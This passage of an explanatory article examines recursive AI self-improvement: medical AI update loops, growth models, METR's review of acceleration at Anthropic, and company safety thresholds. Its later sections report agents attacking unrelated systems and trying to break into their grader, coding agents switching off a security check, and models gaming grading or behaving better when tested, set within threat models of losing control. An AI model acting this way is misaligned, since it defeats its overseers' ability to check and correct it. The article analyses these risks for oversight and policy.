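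The first results showed 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the usual group, with 44 per cent fewer scans for radiologists to read in the AI group. But some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of cancers that appear between screenings, which includes those the readers missed, but it took two more years to collect. The rate, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The confidence interval for the ratio, 0.65 to 1.18, includes 1, so the rates may not differ. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers, but not that it reduces the number that appear between screenings. It will take many more years to establish whether fewer women die of breast cancer, and developers who update their model every year would be several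 versions further on by then.

Some outcomes never enter the records. Suppose an AI examines 1,000 skin spots and flags 100, and doctors biopsy those and find 20 cancers. Another five cancers are among the 900 spots that doctors did not biopsy. The AI found 20 of 25 cancers, or 80 per cent, but the hospital's records show no misses. A model trained on those records would learn to classify the five missed cancers as harmless.

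Hospitals also differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, so an update that helps at one needs testing at others. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues found that a widely used warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse at the University of Michigan's hospital than its developer had reported. The developer had put the chance that the system scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without at 0.76 to 0.83. Wong's team found 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5. The system missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients.

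The hardest problem is that a useful prediction changes the outcome. Suppose a model issues an alert when it predicts that a patient's risk of dying is 30 per cent or more. It predicts a 40 per cent risk for one group of patients, and the alert prompts a treatment that halves it. The hospital's records now show that 20 per cent of such patients die. A model retrained on these records will predict a 20 per cent risk for similar patients, so it won't issue an alert and they won't get the treatment that lowered the risk.

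Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this in 2023 with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions. Retraining a model once on data that its own alerts had affected lowered its specificity (the share of patients without the problem who get no alert) by 9 to 39 per cent at the same rate of detection. Updating a model with recent data, as is usually advised, can therefore make it worse. Recording which patients had an alert and what doctors did about it helps. A comparison group whose doctors don't see the prediction also helps, but hospitals can't ethically withhold an alert that they know saves lives.

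Simulation avoids the wait in medicine too. In Agent Hospital, which Junkai Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University introduced in 2024, language models play both doctors and patients. The software assigns each patient a disease, so each diagnosis can be checked immediately. The doctor agents save successful cases and write rules for themselves after mistakes, while their weights stay fixed. After about 10,000 simulated patients, the agents correctly answered 93 per cent of a set of exam questions on lung diseases. This was a real test because the questions came from outside the simulation, but exam questions come with the relevant facts already selected, and the agents treated no real patients. Good results inside a medical loop may also carry over less with each round, as they did for the self-improving system that reads heart traces.

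### Updates that regulators approve in advance

Regulators normally approve one fixed version of a medical device, and a significant change needs a new review. This suits a pacemaker better than software that could improve every month. The FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, on which it issued final guidance in December 2024. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that manufacturers can make changes the FDA authorised as part of the original application, without submitting a new application each time.

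According to the August 2025 edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain three things:

- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The maker of a program that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it for new types of scanner. The plan would name the kinds of scanner, set aside test images from several hospitals, and state the lowest acceptable detection rate. The company can release a retrained version if it meets that standard, and otherwise the old version stays in use. A version that looked for tumours would need its own review because it would have a new purpose.

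This is a self-improvement loop with a fixed outside evaluator. The company can change the model, but it generally needs the FDA's approval to change the plan, which sets the standard for accepting a new version. Under the plan, the company doesn't have to wait for the regulator before each update, but it still has to wait for evidence. The plan therefore works best where experts can label old scans correctly, and much less well where the right answer depends on how patients fare years later.

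The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. If a high-risk system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as a "substantial modification", so they don't require a new assessment. But medical software must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. If a device needs outside certification, a certifying organisation called a notified body generally has to approve changes that could affect safety or performance. The AI Act's exemption doesn't by itself remove that requirement, so a company could have its retraining plan accepted under the AI Act and still need a notified body's approval before hospitals receive the new version.

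## When improvement speeds itself up, and what has been measured

An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without a long trial or a regulator's approval. If the model speeds up the research, the next model arrives sooner and may speed it up further. But ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so the cycle can speed up or slow down.

### Feedback that fades and feedback that grows

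Cunningham and colleagues model the loop with two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, rises when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given standard. By their figures, better algorithms cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Higher efficiency raises the capability, $C$, of the models a company can train. More capable models then help find the next improvements, which raises $\dot A$, the rate at which efficiency grows.

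An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. The model has one for each step of the loop ($A$ to $C$, then $C$ to $\dot A$), and another for the direct effect of past progress on new progress. The direct effect covers both the tools that earlier discoveries provide and the easy ideas they use up. With staff and computing power constant, progress speeds itself up if:

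$$\mathcal{E} \;=\; \varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} \;>\; 1$$

The threshold is one because growth is measured as a percentage. Once $A$ has doubled, a company has to add twice as much to it each year to keep growing at the same rate. The direct effect alone normally falls well short of that doubling. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have kept growing steadily only by employing more and more researchers.

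Here are two invented cases. In both, the direct elasticity is 0.4, and a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent. In the first, a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up progress by 0.5 per cent, so the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. In the second, it speeds up progress by 0.8 per cent, and the total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.04. If efficiency takes a year to double the first time, later doublings take:

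| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second doubling | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 48 months |
| 1.04 | 12 months | 11.7 months | 9.1 months |

The first loop fades, while the second accelerates slowly, taking ten doublings to shorten its doubling time by a quarter. If the second loop's elasticities never changed, its doubling times would shrink fast enough for efficiency to become infinite after about 37 years. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for growth like this, where capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Passing the threshold therefore doesn't mean that an explosion is close. That depends on how far above one the total is and how long it stays there.

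### Where the loop loses strength

Nathan Lambert reserves "recursive self-improvement" for faster-than-exponential growth and calls a weaker loop "lossy self-improvement". The second term fits the case where models help build their successors but part of each gain is lost in each cycle. Much of the disagreement about the loop's future is over how large these losses are and whether they will grow.

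The need for experiments can limit the gains, because researchers have to test their ideas on real models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and experiments used the rest. Suppose AI agents let researchers do ten times as much work with the same number of chips. If labour and experiments matter equally and each can partly replace the other, research output might rise by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If every idea needs its own full experiment, output doesn't rise at all. Attempts to find out which case is closer to the truth have been inconclusive.

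The final training run can also be a bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for the largest models (2.5-fold a year) than for small ones (1.5-fold), so some improvements may help little until a company has enough computing power to use them. A less pessimistic explanation is that researchers looked for ideas that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year, and they might find other kinds if the supply stopped growing.

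It is harder to assess whether a shortage of data would slow progress. Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text, and a company can filter the same text well only once. Others think better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the data they have, which would make a shortage less likely. AI systems may also be able to design new training tasks themselves.

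If AI can't judge which research directions are worth following, people still have to, and their time limits how much AI agents can contribute. Each additional agent then adds less than the one before.

Progress may also come in spurts, because AI helps with some parts of training more than others. Suppose two parts of the process each use half the computing power, and AI improves only one. By Amdahl's law, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient. Some parts also have limited room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to bring the biggest gains where checking takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. Self-improvement could accelerate while easy gains remain and then slow down.

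### Narrow and broad capability

Acceleration may also be limited to some kinds of capability, which a single number for capability would not show. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on narrow capability. An AI company's algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while its models get only slightly better at running a business or treating a patient.

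They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with most of the gains in software, games, mathematics and other areas where a program can check the answer. The gains could still spread if, for instance, a system optimizing only for benchmark scores discovered how to learn a new job from a few examples, which would help in almost every area.

Broad capability also speeds up improvement by making products better, which brings in revenue and investment to pay for more chips and data. This can relieve some bottlenecks, and could sustain an acceleration even if the algorithmic loop were too weak to do so alone. But building data centres takes time and needs local consent. Opposition from residents led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

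### The 15 per cent threshold

To compare the model with real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, AI agents and experiments into a single quantity called research effort, $R$. The condition becomes:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\;\times\;\varepsilon_{R,C}\;\times\;\varepsilon_{C,A}\;>\;1$$

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes this term about 1. The last term is about 6.5, based on how training computing power affects scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. There is almost no direct evidence about the middle term, the effect of capability on research effort, so they calculate how large it would have to be, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

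The self-improvement loop sustains its own acceleration only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

They roughly estimate the actual effect by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity then, but Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a fourfold gain is 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

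Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic values its AI as much as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. The post calls this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that AI speeds up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, compared with a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps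 them.

These figures don't all measure the same thing, but the same calculation shows how far each is from the threshold:

| Estimate | Speed-up | Gain per point, over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI* | 1.6 | 3% |
| METR's survey | 2 | 4% |
| Anthropic's staff | 4 | 9% |
| Needed to reach the threshold | 9.4 | 15% |

An estimate based on how much code engineers merge is higher than the figure in the table's first row. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if engineers merge eight times as much code and its quality hasn't fallen, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. A gain in people's productivity raises total research effort by a smaller percentage, because people are only one input to research.

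The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If it grows sixfold a year, the threshold rises to about 25 per cent. In METR's note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

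The trend may be more useful than the 9 per cent figure, which is an average over a period that began when AI was of doubtful value to engineers. The effect has probably grown since, so the latest models could be worth more per point than the average, even if the average is too high.

### Improvements that spread between companies

A self-improvement loop has a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, which is the average number of people each patient infects. The loop's number is how much further improvement each improvement leads to in the next development cycle, after allowing for rising difficulty. Gains compound from cycle to cycle if this number is above one and shrink toward zero if it is below one.

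The reproduction number doesn't measure the speed of progress. A company with excellent researchers can advance quickly while the number is below one, and the number can pass one before anyone notices an acceleration. Cycle length also matters, because gains that compound yearly take much longer to become visible than gains that compound monthly.

Improvements also spread between companies through published papers, staff who change jobs, and products that competitors can study. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.6 of a similar improvement at the same company in the next cycle, and 0.5 of one at the other. A gain of 1 would shrink to 0.6 and then 0.36 if the companies were isolated, but with the exchange, the total across both grows to 1.1 and then 1.21. The industry can therefore have a self-amplifying loop even if no single company does, and measurements at one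 company could miss it.

### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, whether AI was the reason, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

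Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger thezvi notes that recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document.

From all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its staff disagreed about the evidence.

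METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power didn't cause the speed-up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start it, but METR's researchers doubt that these explain why it has lasted. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

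The timing supports this explanation, since the faster trend began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. But these figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. AI was still mostly assisting human researchers, with only early signs of it doing important work by itself.

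METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training, experiments and data, and found no evidence of one that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the more pessimistic versions of the growth model, at least in the short term. METR isn't confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

The public can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's report, including most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish said explaining the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable if improvements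 spread between companies, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement for the part of the result that matters most to recursive self-improvement.

### How firm is the doubling?

Rodriguez describes another reading of the test scores, by the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and larger runs often bring a one-time jump in ability. If the jump won't recur, the underlying trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR believes in the doubling mainly because of other evidence, and that the scores are only the main evidence Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the result more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is a fair answer to Ord, but it depends on evidence that neither side can show readers.

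A rise in the rate of progress doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR gives reasons to think that Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, was unusually slow. The speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, so part of it could be Anthropic catching up. Epoch AI also found an earlier acceleration in several measures of AI ability, around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Those models were trained with a new technique and work through a problem at length before they answer.

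The index also consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. If AI research has sped up mainly on those tasks, the index will exaggerate the gain on other tasks. It can also miss real progress. Scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, according to METR, although AI has started to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave a factor of about two. This makes a real acceleration on checkable tasks very likely, although Ord's lower figure remains possible. It is much less certain how much AI contributed to the acceleration, and there is no comparable measurement for work that is hard to grade.

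### Twice as fast, but not yet self-sustaining

A doubled pace is compatible with the calculation that feedback is still too weak. METR measured the pace of progress while Anthropic kept adding computing power, whereas the threshold describes what would happen if staff and computing power stopped growing.

The growth model allows both results. If outside research effort grows at a steady rate $g$, then as long as the total elasticity is below one, efficiency settles at a growth rate proportional to:

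$$\frac{g}{1-\mathcal{E}}$$

With a direct elasticity of 0.4 and no help from AI, the growth rate is $g/0.6$. If AI adds a loop of strength 0.3, the total rises to 0.7 and the growth rate doubles to $g/0.3$. AI causes the entire speed-up, since outside effort is growing no faster than before. But because the total is still below one, the growth rate would halve with every further tenfold rise in efficiency if the company stopped adding people and chips.

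This example shows only that the two findings are compatible. The 9 per cent estimate covers models up to Claude Opus 4.8, while METR's data included stronger models that finished training as late as October. Feedback may have grown stronger in the meantime. If about five points on the index separate the two models, the reported rise from 6-fold to 12-fold productivity would amount to 15 per cent per point, and more if the gap is smaller. But informal reports of productivity are a poor measure of research effort.

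If AI progress kept speeding up while staff and computing power stayed constant, that would be much clearer evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. Leading companies are unlikely to stop adding staff or computing power just to test this, so researchers have to estimate indirectly how much AI progress speeds up further progress.

### Anthropic's own threshold

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic meets one of its safety policy's thresholds for automated research if it observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress further. The policy distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which could happen without doubling progress.

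In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed that threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, but that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

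On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the filing was about where the company's research is heading rather than a single model. Acting on expectations makes sense because by the time an acceleration shows up in test scores, the research behind it is months old. But Anthropic didn't say in the filing how much faster it expects to go, or when. McCandlish had promised the company's own analysis within weeks of METR's report, and the brief statement in the filing gives outsiders much less to examine than METR did.

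### How fast could it get?

Much larger gains in researchers' productivity may lie behind a doubling of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result:

1. Capability depends on both better algorithms and more training computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
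2. Algorithms depend on both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, work has to speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more work. Cotra's rough figure for the current speed-up is 10.

This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the two estimates may agree by chance. The calculation assumes that AI caused most of the doubling, so it can't be evidence for that. The second step also relies on a simple formula for how labour and experiments combine, and nobody has managed to measure that relationship well.

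Cotra argues that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. In the same calculation, however, making researchers ten times as fast only doubles the overall pace, and they have to keep getting faster just to maintain it. The extrapolation is plausible only if AI's help grows quickly enough to more than offset these effects.

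METR's report has changed several forecasts. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Rodriguez reports that Greenblatt now thinks superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely because of the result, and that Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the share of research that Claude leads, and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

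Earlier forecasts were more cautious. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) whether growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The pace of progress at one company has since roughly doubled, so those forecasts now look too low. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic made a forecast about autonomy rather than acceleration, giving a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

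A few measurements could narrow this range without revealing how any model works. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish how much of their research budget goes to AI agents, experiments and people. Companies could also randomly assign some teams more agents and others more computing power, then compare their progress. An easier option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would help almost as much as doubling both, experiments aren't yet slowing the loop.

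## How a fast loop could escape human control, and the limits proposed

A company whose models improve twice as fast can keep control of them if its checks speed up as much. The argument that recursive self-improvement could end in catastrophe gives reasons to think the checks will fall behind:

1. Models become more capable faster than people can find out what they can do and how they behave.
2. To keep up, companies hand more of the checking to AI.
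3. Flaws that the checks miss pass to successors, which are more capable and have more access.
4. By the time people notice, they can no longer correct the system.

Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a capable system with a slightly wrong goal might try to secure them even if it doesn't hate people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that evidence for one step of the argument doesn't automatically support the others.

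### What supports each premise

Outside checks at Anthropic have already fallen behind the training of new models. On 5 November 2026, METR published its review of the company's risk assessment for the models it had on 15 July, and agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more models, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic also reviews models itself before its staff use them, so the delay affected only the outside check.

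Companies have also begun to hand some of the checking to AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring of its models' work inside the company and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. People still make the decisions, but relying on an AI checker is dangerous when they can't tell whether it is right. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the judge came to accept nearly every answer, though most were wrong.

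The evidence that flaws pass to successors comes mostly from small experiments, such as the coding agents that kept switching off a security check. The evidence about access is stronger. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) points out that AI systems doing research inside companies have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence later models. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also considers rogue employees, so the third premise could hold even if every model did what its developers intended. But there is no public evidence of a leading model deliberately passing a hidden goal to its successor.

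*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was minimal. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could hijack computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can pursue a score in harmful ways, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to stop them.

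The fourth premise is mostly conjecture, but a simple calculation shows why speed matters. If a flaw takes $d$ months to find and a new generation arrives every $T$ months, about $d/T$ generations inherit the flaw before anyone finds it. A flaw that takes six months to find would pass to one generation if new models arrive twice a year and to six if they arrive monthly. In the monthly case, undoing the damage would mean discarding six models and everything built with them, which a company might be reluctant to do even if no model resisted.

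Human extinction would require much more to go wrong. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so attempts to intervene, adapt and recover would all have to fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanent disempowerment separately because it could happen without a sudden disaster. People could delegate one decision after another until they had no realistic way to regain control.

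### Why safety might improve more slowly

Capability is often easier to score than safety. A developer can reliably detect a five-point gain on a coding benchmark with about 1,570 tasks per version. Suppose the developer also wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a model sabotages fewer than one task in 10,000. If $p$ is that rate, the number of tasks the model must complete without any sabotage is:

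$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} = 30{,}000$$

Someone also has to be able to recognise sabotage in each of those tasks. And if the model behaves better whenever it detects a test, even 30,000 clean results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

AI can speed up safety research too. Anthropic's agents found better remedies for known failures than experienced researchers had proposed, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. But models have done little better than chance at judging which safety projects are worth pursuing. If half of safety research has a usable score and AI makes that half ten times faster, safety research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times faster, and capability research that doubled its pace would still outpace it.

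A growing gap between capability and control doesn't prove that people are losing control, since the safeguards may have started with a comfortable margin. But a gap that stays the same size may already be dangerous. Nobody can calculate how much margin is left, because there is no common scale for measuring capability and control.

### How worried researchers are

Field (2026) writes in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at leading AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other. Field and two colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in 2025. All but two thought that an intelligence explosion could follow if AI took over AI research, and 20 considered such automation a severe and urgent risk, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). The academics were more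 sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Almost everyone favoured more transparency, but they were split on whether governments should set "red lines".

These 25 people weren't a random sample, and those who said an explosion could happen didn't necessarily expect one. The interviews also took place before most of the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic. Some researchers have since given much more urgent warnings. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. There is good evidence that this happens, but the three-year estimate is Christiano's own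 judgement.

The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun sees more continuity with the past. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), he points out that people have used each generation of models to write code for the next for years, and says that attempts to have models train new ones have brought minor improvements, not big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, replies that companies are now much closer to those leaps, and calls the pursuit of full autonomy probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

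Peter Bentley raises a more basic objection. Live Science reports him as saying that programs have improved themselves through feedback for decades, but that doing without human expertise and physical infrastructure is much harder. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could improve without limit inside a computer. It is less reassuring about control, because a system could become dangerous without building its own chips if companies keep building them for it. The need for real-world testing also protects people only if developers wait for the results.

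In 2025, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta proposed "co-improvement" as a safer goal. They want developers to train AI to do research together with people, from choosing ideas to running experiments, so that the people become better researchers too. They argue that this would also be faster than trying to remove people from the research. That is plausible while models are poor judges of research directions. But if models stop needing human help, a company that keeps people involved may fall behind one that doesn't, and co-improvement would then need some rule to protect it.

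Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organisations take decades to adopt a powerful technology, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and that this delay leaves time to adapt. Medicine fits this description well. But AI companies adopt their own models almost at once. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore limit what a dangerous system could reach, but it would not slow the loop that produces it.

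### Thresholds that companies judge for themselves

The largest AI companies have safety policies that call for more precautions once AI automates enough of their research, but their thresholds differ. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI as a substantial cause. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its highest level at a fivefold pace sustained for several months, or an AI that outperforms human research scientists. OpenAI said it would halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a level for models that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. A company could reach Anthropic's threshold long before either of the others.

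The companies measure their own progress and decide for themselves when they have crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found the evidence inadequate. The survey was too small, its wording and answer options were poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

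METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and there were no reports that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but the survey might have produced equally reassuring results for a dangerous model. The company's current threshold counts partial automation, which addresses one of METR's objections.

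A threshold also needs a consequence for crossing it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticises Anthropic for dropping its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic has since announced that it met its research threshold. It is still developing more capable models, though it has postponed the next large training run.

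### Reporting and outside evaluators

Governments have little data for judging how close a company is to any of these thresholds. Sarma and colleagues found that AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. They look for policies that would work well whether progress is fast or slow, and regular reporting of these figures would fit that aim. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also finds the existing evidence insufficient for forecasting automated AI research, and notes that early transparency laws don't focus on such research.

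Reporting automation shares would work only if companies measured them the same way. A company can change its reported share by dividing the same work into different tasks, or by rating the tasks with a model that gives higher scores. An outside reviewer would have to check the method as well as the reported number.

Amodei proposes that every leading company give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. The precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI is allowing some form of them.

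Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal powers, these evaluators are there because the companies invited them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, asks companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and to have a board committee that makes sure they fix any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty.

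Evaluators may also be unable to tell the public what they find, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration show. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, but that AI companies give it free use of their models. Even an evaluator with full access and complete independence could confirm only that a company ran its tests, not that those tests would detect a flaw nobody has thought of.

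### A ceiling on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI models may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their argument that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people no longer understood it.

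To set the limits, OpenAI favours perplexity, used together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. During pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, a program reduces the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

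Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable, because later reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly without changing it. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the reply, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's own models. Lower loss means better prediction, and the last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

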